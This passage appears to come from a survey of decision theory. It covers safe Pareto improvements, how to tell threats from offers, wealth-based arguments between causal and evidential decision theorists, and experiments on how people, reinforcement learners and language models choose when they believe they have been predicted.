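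Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study token games in which the players' own payoffs keep the structure of the original game. This is hard because making a crash less harmful would make going straight more attractive. They therefore let players destroy some of their own payoff, transfer payoff to each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outside party. In their experiments, these methods substantially outperform earlier ones.

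In a program game, players can instead build the improvement into their programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games (2024)* calls this "renegotiation". The programs compute what they would do by default, and if another outcome would be better for everyone, they switch to it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria (2025)* applies similar reasoning to an outsider who must choose a game for Alice and Bob without knowing which equilibrium they would reach.

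DiGiovanni warns that players may not adopt these improvements, since some may already have made incompatible commitments. The improvements also do not change the players' bargaining power. If Bob's program would have swerved, Alice still gets 1 and Bob gets −1, so each still has a reason to commit first.

### Telling threats from offers

An agent who refuses all threats must be able to tell a threat from an offer. The driver who finds the hitchhiker in the desert also demands $1,000 and will leave her there if she won't pay. If she treats this as blackmail and refuses, she will probably die.

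Gauthier's test for a threat is whether carrying it out would leave the person who makes it worse off. The mechanical blackmailer is making a threat because publishing the information would cost him $1,000,000. The driver would lose nothing by leaving the hitchhiker behind, so he is making an offer. Arbital similarly suggests defining blackmail as threatening to harm oneself in order to harm someone else, with both harms measured against the Nash equilibrium. But Chicken has one equilibrium in which Alice swerves and another in which Bob does, so this definition doesn't determine which of them is making the threat.

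Arbital also points out a loophole in which a blackmailer could alter his own preferences so that he enjoyed carrying out the threat, then claim he was only asking for compensation for not doing so. MacIntosh recommends nearly the same thing to people who want to make credible threats.

An agent who compares whole policies doesn't need a definition of blackmail if she knows what the other person would do when he expects her to refuse. She should pay the driver, who would leave her in the desert, and refuse the mechanical blackmailer, who would do nothing. If a newspaper had offered a different blackmailer $500 for the same information, and publication wouldn't hurt him, he would sell it if he expected her to refuse. She should pay him $1,000 to keep quiet, even if most people would call it blackmail. But when the other person is also choosing a policy, what he would do depends on whether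 he expects her to hold out, and they are playing Chicken again.

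## Tests used to rank the rules

Every rule described so far does badly in some cases. A CDT agent gets only a thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent pays the sender of a letter about termites, and an FDT agent can lose a million dollars to a blackmailer who ignores his forecasts. Supporters of each rule cite the others' losses, so they need a standard for deciding which losses count against a rule.

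### Why the smart aren't rich

The oldest test compares how much money each rule's followers make. One-boxers get millions, and they ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. He says "the riches were reserved for the irrational", since the predictor enriches people it expects to choose irrationally.

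Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this answer. He tried to construct the reverse case, in which a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make whichever choice EDT forbids. No such case is possible, because if EDT forbade one-boxing, one-boxers would find the million, and EDT would then recommend one-boxing. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing. An EDT agent can therefore never be sure, as she chooses, that the choice she considers irrational will pay far better. Lewis called the result a standoff, since one-boxers can consistently treat wealth as a sign of rationality and two-boxers can consistently deny that it is one. Adam Bales also argues, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), that the wealth argument leaves the dispute unresolved.

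Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* continues the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants, Erica, who one-boxed, and Chloe, who two-boxed. In an earlier round with transparent boxes, a third contestant, Fred, saw a million in one box and took only that box. He went home richer than Erica, but she thinks he was foolish to leave the thousand behind. She says their winnings can't be fairly compared because he had different evidence and so faced a different choice. Chloe replies that her winnings can't be fairly compared with Erica's either, since Erica had more money in front of her. She proposes comparing what each option would earn from the boxes a two-boxer usually gets. With a 90% reliable predictor, two-boxing earns $101,000 on average from those boxes, and one-boxing would have earned $100,000. On this view, the sign of a rational choice is how much wealth it creates,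 not how much the chooser ends up with.

### Equal opportunity

Ian Wells develops the same complaint in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), using a variant in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who takes one box every month will become far richer than a green-eyed agent who takes both, but only because of her eyes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have the feature it looks for. A one-boxer can answer that an agent's choice tells her nothing new about her eye colour, which she already knows, but does tell her something about the scan. Still, Wells is surely right that wealth is better evidence of good choices when everyone has the same opportunities.

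Wells therefore looks for a problem in which EDT and CDT agents have equal opportunities but end up with different amounts. Arntzenius had already proposed one. In it, the Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win her bet. Either way, EDT recommends the Red Sox, since she would rather win $2 than $1 and lose $1 than $2. She then loses 70 cents a game on average. But a CDT agent who hears that she will lose can't settle on a team, because whichever team she expects to bet on, she should think it will lose. Wells concludes that a CDT agent can't count on betting on the Yankees every time, so the comparison fails.

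In Wells's own case, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. A predictor forecasts whether she will pay and then sets a light. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and it expects her not to pay, and off if the box holds the bill and it expects her to pay. Otherwise it tosses a coin. She can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is infallible, the EDT values of her options, before any $2,000 fee, are:

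| | Light on | Light off | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay $3,000 for it | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have expected her to pay, and the light would then be on only if the box held the cheque, so she is certain of $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two-thirds. Similar reasoning leads her to pay when the light is off. An EDT agent foresees that she will pay $3,000 whatever she sees, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average, although the same coin determined the contents of both agents' boxes.

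A defender of EDT may say that this agent does worse only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't commit in advance either and still does better. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells's story could describe any of four decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson takes Ahmed's point to be that the two agents start with different evidence, since each knows which theory she will follow after seeing the light. Weatherson responds that this objection would also undermine the original wealth argument, because one-boxers and two-boxers have different expectations about what is in the opaque box.

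Weatherson also describes a game that avoids the objection. Only the agent sees how a fair coin lands. She says "up" or "down", and a demon who has correctly forecast her plan then tries to guess how the coin landed.

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "down" | 0 | 44 |

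Every theory recommends "up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent says "down". She expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess correctly, which gives her 44. If she said "up", the demon would have foreseen the same word on either result and would guess at random, giving her 34 on average. But because she says "down" on tails, her "up" on heads reveals the result to the demon. She gets 40 on heads, so her overall average is 42. Gallow's rule for grading acts recommends "up" on tails too, so the demon always guesses at random and the agent averages 127.

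This doesn't show that Gallow's rule is better. If the 400 were replaced with a figure below 60, the EDT agent would do better on average, even though the change wouldn't affect what either rule recommends on tails, the only case where they differ. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently use the wealth argument, but leaves open whether policy theorists can. An agent who compared whole policies would take the 400 into account and choose the policy with the higher average.

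### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the dispute over wealth as a disagreement about what to vary in an imaginary experiment. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in both the standard problem and the version with transparent boxes. If the experimenter instead lets the forecast vary with the act, as a supporter of EDT would, one-boxing does better in the standard problem, but two-boxing still does better with transparent boxes.

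Greene's own test varies the agent's decision theory. It starts when the agent could adopt a theory, before the predictor examines her, and counts all the results that follow. On this "success-first" view, a rational act is one recommended by the theory that brings its users the best average results. With transparent boxes, EDT and CDT both fail this test, because their users usually get a thousand dollars, while people who would leave the thousand behind usually get a million. The one-boxer's wealth in the standard problem is therefore no reason to adopt EDT.

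By the same test, an agent should smoke in the lesion case, where neither the act nor the theory affects whether the agent gets cancer. The agent should also pay for a coin whose toss Death can't foresee, because half of those who pay survive.

Greene thinks existing theories only partly meet this standard. McClennen's resolute agent must actually have made a plan, so she two-boxes if she first hears of the predictor after the forecast. Meacham's agent evaluates strategies by the credences she should have before she has any evidence. On the causal reading, the best strategy depends on her prior credence that the predictor has not yet made its forecast. If this prior credence is below 0.001 and the predictor is almost perfect, she two-boxes.

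Greene's causal version is also limited, because no theory an agent adopts could have influenced a forecast made before she was born. Greene says an experiment with such a forecast tests whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. FDT might avoid this limit, since it doesn't require her theory to cause the forecast.

Greene's main reason for varying theories is that if two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the more rational one should tend to do better. A causal theorist can reject this and accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off. Greene thinks that anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should say so.

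### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent misses out on money that she never had. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an offer that costs her money of her own, although she is free to refuse it. Two boxes are for sale at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she expected the agent not to buy. The seller's forecasts are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the agent buys, she gets on average

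0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent doesn't let her credences vary with her purchase. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her credences that the seller expected her to buy nothing, the first box and the second box. Her credence that the first box holds money is p₀ + p₂, and for the second it is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀

The two boxes' probabilities of holding money add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more. Buying that box has a causal utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and refusing has a causal utility of 0, so a causal decision theorist buys. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty.

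The seller's predictions don't need to be very accurate. With 55% accuracy and a prize of $2.10, buying one of the boxes still has an expected net gain of at least 5 cents under CDT, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's second scenario turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The agent can't bind herself on Monday to refuse the boxes. She knows that she will otherwise buy one at an expected loss of $0.25, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20. She could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss. An agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday.

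People are predictable even in games where being predictable makes them lose, which counts against the objection that no one could predict a true follower of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the agent were a deterministic program, a seller who knew its code could predict it perfectly. An agent might escape by tossing a coin to choose a box, but CDT never strictly prefers the coin. If the seller could see the toss and would then empty both boxes, CDT would advise against tossing it.

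Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such cases. This is awkward for causal theorists, because the cases resemble the problem they use to argue for it.

They could also accept the loss as the result of a harmless change of perspective. A CDT agent would pay to commit to one-boxing before the forecast and then refuse to one-box afterwards. An EDT agent makes a similar reversal once she sees inside transparent boxes. The CDT agent changes because she has lost her influence over the forecast, and the EDT agent because she has learned what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday.

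Causal theorists could instead modify CDT. If the agent has no unpredictable coin to flip, a rule that permits only ratifiable acts forbids both buying either box and refusing to buy. Under a version of CDT that requires following the best plan from Monday, she avoids paying the $0.20 but still buys a box when there is no Monday decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about an agent who has several sets of credences and judges each act by the least favourable set. She refuses both boxes, since either may well be empty. She still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 under every set. The last option is to give up CDT for a theory that recommends one-boxing.

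Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices* (2021), denies that CDT recommends buying a box. He thinks CDT recommends an act only if it maximises expected utility at the time of choice, after the agent has taken her own inclinations into account, and neither purchase does. On his view, she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how she will resolve her indecision, she makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz could understand someone saying that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of her options. This avoids the charge that CDT recommends a loss, but it gives no advice to an agent facing a good predictor.

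Schwarz finds a case of Gallow's more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose she takes A. If she expects to keep it, she should think B holds $100. If she expects to swap, she should think A holds the bill and B is empty. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so CDT recommends paying $60 to swap. If the predictor is infallible, she ends up with an empty box and is down $60, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

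Indecision doesn't help the agent here, because swapping looks better to her whatever she expects. Schwarz replies that the predictor has treated the two agents differently, putting nothing in the EDT agent's first box and a bill in the CDT agent's. This is the same reply Lewis gave, and it is harder to accept when the agent pays the $60 herself.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* suggests that such cases are common. If an agent's causal and evidential expectations differ, a bookmaker can offer her one bet on the outcome as she acts and another immediately afterwards. She evaluates the first bet using CDT and the second given what she has done, and the bookmaker can profit from the difference.

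### Newcomb University

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) tests both rules against common sense in a short play. Professor Causey is showing a potential donor, Ms. Neutra, around a laboratory, and he gives himself a painful shock at every electrical outlet they pass. He explains that each outlet scans the brains of people approaching it to predict whether they will touch it. If it predicts that they will, it shocks them when they touch it and slightly harder if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it. Touching is better in both cases. Children, cats and first-year students avoid the outlets and don't get shocked, and nobody has ever heard the melody.

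A week later Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who takes out a stun gun and prepares to shock her for her own good. Last week a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would do this, and it gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia therefore expects Neutra to have had one shock in total if she fires and twenty if she doesn't. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week, but when she tries to tell Evidentia, Evidentia covers her own ears. If Evidentia knew, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have predicted that and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

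Neutra calls both Causey and Evidentia irrational. They reply that the two situations have the same structure, so anyone who condemns one of them should approve of the other. When they ask her which rule condemns both, she cannot name one.

Elga agrees that the structure is the same and doesn't look for such a rule. He suspects that irrelevant details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the cases. For example, readers may half suspect that Causey's outlets are ordinary ones, in which case he should leave them alone even under CDT. Elga concludes that defenders of either theory should also explain why the opposite answer is tempting. His play weakens any argument that rests on one rule's absurd behaviour, because changing the details of the story makes the other rule look just as absurd.

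### Which problems are fair

Any decision theory looks bad in a problem where a demon kills its followers. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that every theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people simply for using the rival. Greene excludes these cases by requiring a problem to be "theory-extensional", which means that the conditions for reward and punishment don't essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem passes this test because the predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, whether they follow EDT or FDT or one-box for some other reason. Greene therefore denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. It rewards predicted one-boxing, which two-boxers think is irrational.

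Winnings alone may not show whether a problem rewards agents for their decision theory or for their expected choice. In a population of EDT and CDT agents, a machine that rewards EDT agents fills the same boxes as one that rewards expected one-boxers. The two machines differ only for agents with another reason to one-box, such as a CDT agent who bound herself in advance to do so.

Greene's condition is also too weak to make wealth a good test. Wells's blue-eyed agents get rich in a problem that makes no reference to decision theories. A stricter condition would require rewards to depend only on acts and forecasts of acts. But with transparent boxes, the forecast is about what the agent would do if she saw both boxes full, which may never happen. If hypothetical acts count, the problem is fair, and both EDT and CDT do badly in it. Counting only her response to the choice she actually faces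 would exclude this problem, along with the counterfactual mugging and the bomb. People who choose policies will want to include these problems, while people who choose acts have reason to leave them out.

### Rules that recommend their own replacement

A CDT agent would sometimes choose to stop following CDT. Suppose she learns on Monday that a predictor with 99% accuracy will scan her brain on Tuesday and offer her the boxes on Wednesday. Becoming a one-boxer before the scan would make the opaque box much more likely to be full, so under CDT the change is worth $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. If the scan had already happened on Sunday, the change would be worth −$1,000, because it would only make her give up the $1,000.

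Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, but EDT has the same problem. In Wells's case with the light, EDT would advise an agent to make sure she followed CDT, if she could. Wells finds this strange, because the agent doesn't expect to become irrational, lose information or change her values. Even FDT can fail this test, since an agent who knows she will be the volunteer in the 1,000-player dilemma has a reason not to adopt it.

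CDT's verdicts on Monday and Wednesday are consistent because changing the agent's brain on Monday affects the forecast, while taking a box on Wednesday doesn't. Elga lists a similar reply that causal theorists could give about Causey. They could grant that he may be irrational not to turn himself into someone who leaves the outlets alone, or not to find another job, but deny that this counts against CDT. The result would refute CDT only if a correct theory could never recommend that its followers abandon it. No theory meets that standard in every problem, because someone could always pay people to abandon it. The result still matters to anyone designing an agent that predictors will later examine, because CDT recommends that the designer install a different rule.

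### Comparing whole populations

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes up the designer's question on a larger scale. Sjölander complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes a measure suited to an official who can influence how people decide, for instance through education:

E(U(d)) = the average utility in a population if everyone's decision theory were set to d

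To calculate this, Sjölander writes each situation as a set of equations that give every variable in terms of its causes. The agent's decision theory is one of the variables, and so is her own model of the situation. An agent is a particular setting, ε, of all the background factors. Three theories then choose the act a that maximises different quantities:

EDT: E(U | A = a), the average utility of people who do a

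CDT: E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone did a

Personal decision theory: E(U(a, ε) | ε), the utility this agent would get from a

Personal decision theory is Sjölander's own proposal. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and the other 40% not smoking, and that each person gets 1 from the act that suits her and 0 from the other. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke and get 0.6 on average. Under personal decision theory, each would do what suited her, and the average would be 1.

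Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. The proofs assume that the agents' models are correct wherever their theory uses them, and that a person's theory affects her utility only through her act. The first assumption gives followers of personal decision theory an enormous advantage, since each knows exactly what every act would bring her, while followers of CDT know only averages. Many causal theorists would say that an agent should use everything she knows about herself anyway, and Sjölander suspects that some already understand CDT this way.

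The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect the agent's theory. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend two-boxing, while EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander assumes that theories which recommend the same act to everyone also lead to the same forecasts. Let Δ be how much more likely a forecast of two-boxing would be if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. With the usual prizes, the average under CDT minus the average under EDT is

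$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001.

| What the forecast depends on | Δ | Better theory |
|---|---|---|
| Only facts that a change of theory leaves alone, such as age or sex | 0 | CDT, by $1,000 |
| Partly the agent's theory | 0.98 | EDT, by $979,000 |
| Entirely the agent's theory | 1 | EDT, by $999,000 |

Δ differs from the predictor's accuracy. A predictor might be right about nearly everyone today because people's schooling is closely linked to how they choose. If an official then taught everyone CDT, the forecasts would stay the same, many would be wrong, and everyone would gain $1,000 by two-boxing. Neal's predictors, which sort people into categories, are of this kind and can be accurate enough to make EDT one-box even when Δ is 0.

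A theory that recommends randomising can do better still. If the predictor always forecast the more likely choice, people who took both boxes 49% of the time would average $1,000,490. Sjölander finds that, in general, the best probability of two-boxing depends on how quickly forecasts of two-boxing become more common as people two-box more often.

Like Greene, Sjölander varies theories rather than acts. A two-boxer can therefore accept every line of the table. She can agree that an official should teach people to one-box when Δ is large, and still say that a person facing the boxes should take both.

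### Facts and the meaning of "rational"

Much of the dispute over these tests is about facts. Once a problem is fully specified, both sides can calculate the payoff from following each rule, and they rarely disagree about the answer. Experiments could test how well a predictor's forecasts track a change in how someone decides, or whether people can choose unpredictably when it benefits them. With these facts and an estimate of how often an agent will meet each kind of predictor, its designer can choose the rule with the best expected results without deciding what rationality is.

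A separate dispute concerns what one person should do once the forecast is fixed. Lewis and a one-boxer can agree on what is in every box and what everyone earns, but still disagree about whether a rational act is the one that does best given what the predictor has already done, or the one performed by people who get the best results. Greene's experiments make the alternatives clearer, but they can't show which variable an experimenter ought to change. Someone who calls two-boxing rational is judging the act by its effects, while a success-first theorist who favors one-boxing is judging the theory behind the act.

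## How people, learning algorithms and language models choose when predicted

Regardless of what makes an act rational, researchers can observe what agents do when they believe someone has predicted them. They have given versions of Newcomb's problem or the twin prisoner's dilemma to paid volunteers, programs that learn from rewards, and language models.

### People who believe that an AI has predicted them

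*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants, about 1,000 of whom played for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take Box B alone or both boxes. The experimenters told some participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take Box B alone, but didn't say how accurate the system was. They told the others that a random device had determined what was in Box B, so taking Box B alone could only lose them $1.

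The first two studies had these rates of one-boxing:

| | Random device | AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second study (601 people), no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second study, after interacting with the system | 15.3% | 42.0% |

The interaction with the AI was a chat about purchases, luck and risk. The experimenters told the chatbot to end by saying that it knew what the participant would do next, but the chat made no significant difference. Across both studies, the odds of one-boxing were 3.39 times as high with the AI predictor as with the random device (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

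Neither EDT nor CDT recommends one-boxing against a random device, so the people who did it probably misunderstood the game or had some unrelated reason. The same is presumably true of some one-boxers in the AI groups. The effect of the supposed prediction is therefore the difference between the columns, which is 15 percentage points in the first study and nearly 30 in the second.

It is tempting to conclude that these extra one-boxers were following EDT, but their beliefs don't fit that very well. In the second study, participants estimated how often the AI would match their choice before they found out what was in Box B. Their average estimate was about 62%. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the accuracy R satisfies

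R × $3 > $1 + (1 − R) × $3

which means that R must be above 2/3. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing is worth $2.14, so someone with the average belief should take both boxes under either rule. Some participants may have given estimates above 2/3, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates on average.

Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they expect their final act to match the one they anticipate. A participant may think the AI has predicted her plan and still feel free to depart from it, in which case she has no reason to leave the dollar behind. A model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning in this way fits the choices best, though only slightly better than a purely evidential model. The experimenters estimated this expectation from the same choices it is supposed to explain and didn't measure it directly.

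The participants' explanations are just as mixed. One wrote that the only way to maximise the return was to commit fully to Box B, which is close to the evidential argument. Others said they expected the AI to predict the cautious choice, so they did the opposite. But if the AI had predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B would have been empty and taking it alone would have earned them nothing.

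One-boxing was more common among people who knew more about AI and among people who liked taking risks. Beliefs about free will and determinism made no detectable difference.

### Everyday cases and repeated play

In the third study, 303 people read about three everyday situations and said what they would do. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, and made an offer only if it predicted that she wouldn't interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company now invites her to an interview. Declining corresponds to one-boxing. Across the three situations, participants chose the one-boxing option 10.6% of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when human experts had. Human predictors had a somewhat larger effect, so people don't give AI any special authority here.

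Some of the situations are better versions of Newcomb's problem than others. In another, a phone company offers a discount to customers it predicts will use little data, and the participant must decide whether to claim a coupon for free data. The company has forecast what kind of customer she is, not whether she will claim the coupon. If she already knows how much data she uses, claiming it gives her little evidence about the forecast, much as smoking gives an agent little evidence about the lesion once she has noticed her craving.

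In the fourth study, 201 participants played the box game five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted one-boxing, and their rate of one-boxing stayed about the same. For the other half, it always predicted two-boxing, so Box B was always empty, and by the last round only about 31% of them one-boxed. That is still twice the rate with the random device in the second study, although participants in that study played only once.

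Over the five rounds, the share of forecasts matching the participants' choices rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though the program never changed its forecasts. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who repeatedly find a box empty learn to take the sure dollar, and might have done so without any supposed predictor. The fourth study had no random device for comparison.

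### What changes when the prediction is real

No AI predicted anything in these studies. In the first study, the program put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group, so one-boxers received $3 and two-boxers received $4. Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. In the AI groups, 42.9% of participants one-boxed. Each of them gave up $1 of a possible $4 if Box B was full, which gives the lower figure, or the only $1 available if it was empty, which gives the higher one.

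This calculation holds the contents of Box B fixed while the choice varies, which is correct here even by a one-boxer's standards because the contents were independent of the choice. The losses would not carry over to an accurate predictor. If a predictor had been right 90% of the time, one-boxers would have averaged $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30. The studies also measure only how people respond to being told about a predictor, not how they would respond to one they had seen succeed.

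*Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* describes an earlier experiment that used real predictions. Researchers recorded participants' mouse movements during the explanation of the task and during the decision, and used them to predict 73% of choices correctly before participants made them. With Nozick's prizes, this accuracy is well above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT start to recommend different choices.

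However, a single accuracy figure can mislead. In Naito and Shirado's second study, about 85% of the participants who faced a random device took both boxes. Always predicting two-boxing would have been right for about 85% of these participants, but wrong for every one-boxer. The average of the accuracies for two-boxers and one-boxers, which is what matters under EDT, would be only 50%. Timing also matters, because mouse movements made during the decision may reflect thinking already under way, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor fills the boxes before the agent starts to deliberate.

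### What a reward learner settles on

Many learning algorithms don't apply a decision rule. A value-based reinforcement learner keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each act. It usually chooses the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries the others. This works well when rewards depend only on what the learner does, but it can fail when they also depend on a prediction of its policy.

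Suppose the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The learner one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but can't foresee which act the learner will randomly draw in a given round, so it forecasts one-boxing with probability p. The opaque box is therefore full with probability p, whichever act the learner draws.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward after one-boxing | Average reward after two-boxing | Average reward overall |
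|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $6 | $5.50 |
| Nearly 0 | $0 | $1 | $1 |

Two-boxing always pays $1 more than one-boxing, so the learner chooses it more often. As p falls, the opaque box is full less often and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays higher. The learner ends up earning about $1 a round, although it could have earned $10 by always one-boxing.

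James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse published a general result about value-based learners in 2021. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues summarise it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies (those that still look best once the predictor expects them), and they may never converge to the best one. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, so these learners can't settle on it.

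The same reward-learning algorithm reaches CDT's answer when the predictor knows only the learner's probabilities, and EDT's answer when the predictor foresees the actual act in each round. In the second case, the rewards the learner records reflect the correlation between act and forecast. If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxing averages $10 × R and two-boxing averages $1 + $10 × (1 − R), so the learner will come to one-box if R is above 0.55.

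Training can favour CDT in games between copies for a similar reason. Many copies of a model might play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, while training reinforces whatever the highest-scoring copies did. If 60% of them cooperate, a cooperator averages 1.8 and a defector 3.4, so training reinforces defection, even though every copy would score higher if all cooperated than if all defected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions a similar argument, that reinforcement learning might push models towards CDT because many algorithms select for acts that cause high reward.

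### A learner that compares policies

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies using infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't assume any of their hypotheses describes the world exactly. Such an agent may keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and judge each policy by its expected reward under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy.

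Their version of Newcomb's problem also has prizes of $1 and $10. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's average reward in dollars is ten times this, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. This comes to

11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11)

The last term is positive when α is above 0.55, so the best policy is always to one-box above that accuracy and always to two-box below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. The same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, some of which involve randomising.

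This is a smaller advance on earlier learners than it might seem. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It one-boxed because the forecast in its model varied with its policy. Any program that used the same model to compare policies by expected reward would also one-box, as would an EDT agent who knew the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues accept that EDT gives the right answer here but think it does so for the wrong reason.

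The agent did learn in a separate test, which had no predictor. It chose repeatedly between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often than the other. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A learner that used ordinary probabilities and started out 99% sure that the world was safe had a rate of 65%, but a similar learner with accurate initial beliefs also had a rate of 4%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it 39.6 short of the best possible total, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary learner. Whether an agent of this kind could learn to one-box from experience remains open.

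### Language models that know how similar their opponent is

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to its opponent, using scores from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each score.

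| Model | How often it cooperated |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0% similarity, rising to always from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falling back to never |
| GPT-4o | Some of the time at every level, rising slowly |

The six models in the first row behaved roughly as an EDT agent would, though the score above which such an agent should cooperate depends on how she interprets it. Suppose a score of X means that the opponent makes the same choice with probability X and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so she should cooperate above 50%. If the opponent would otherwise make the opposite choice, defecting is worth 3 − 2X and the threshold is 75%. In their written reasoning, the models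 usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second. Most of them were therefore more reluctant to cooperate than their own assumptions implied.

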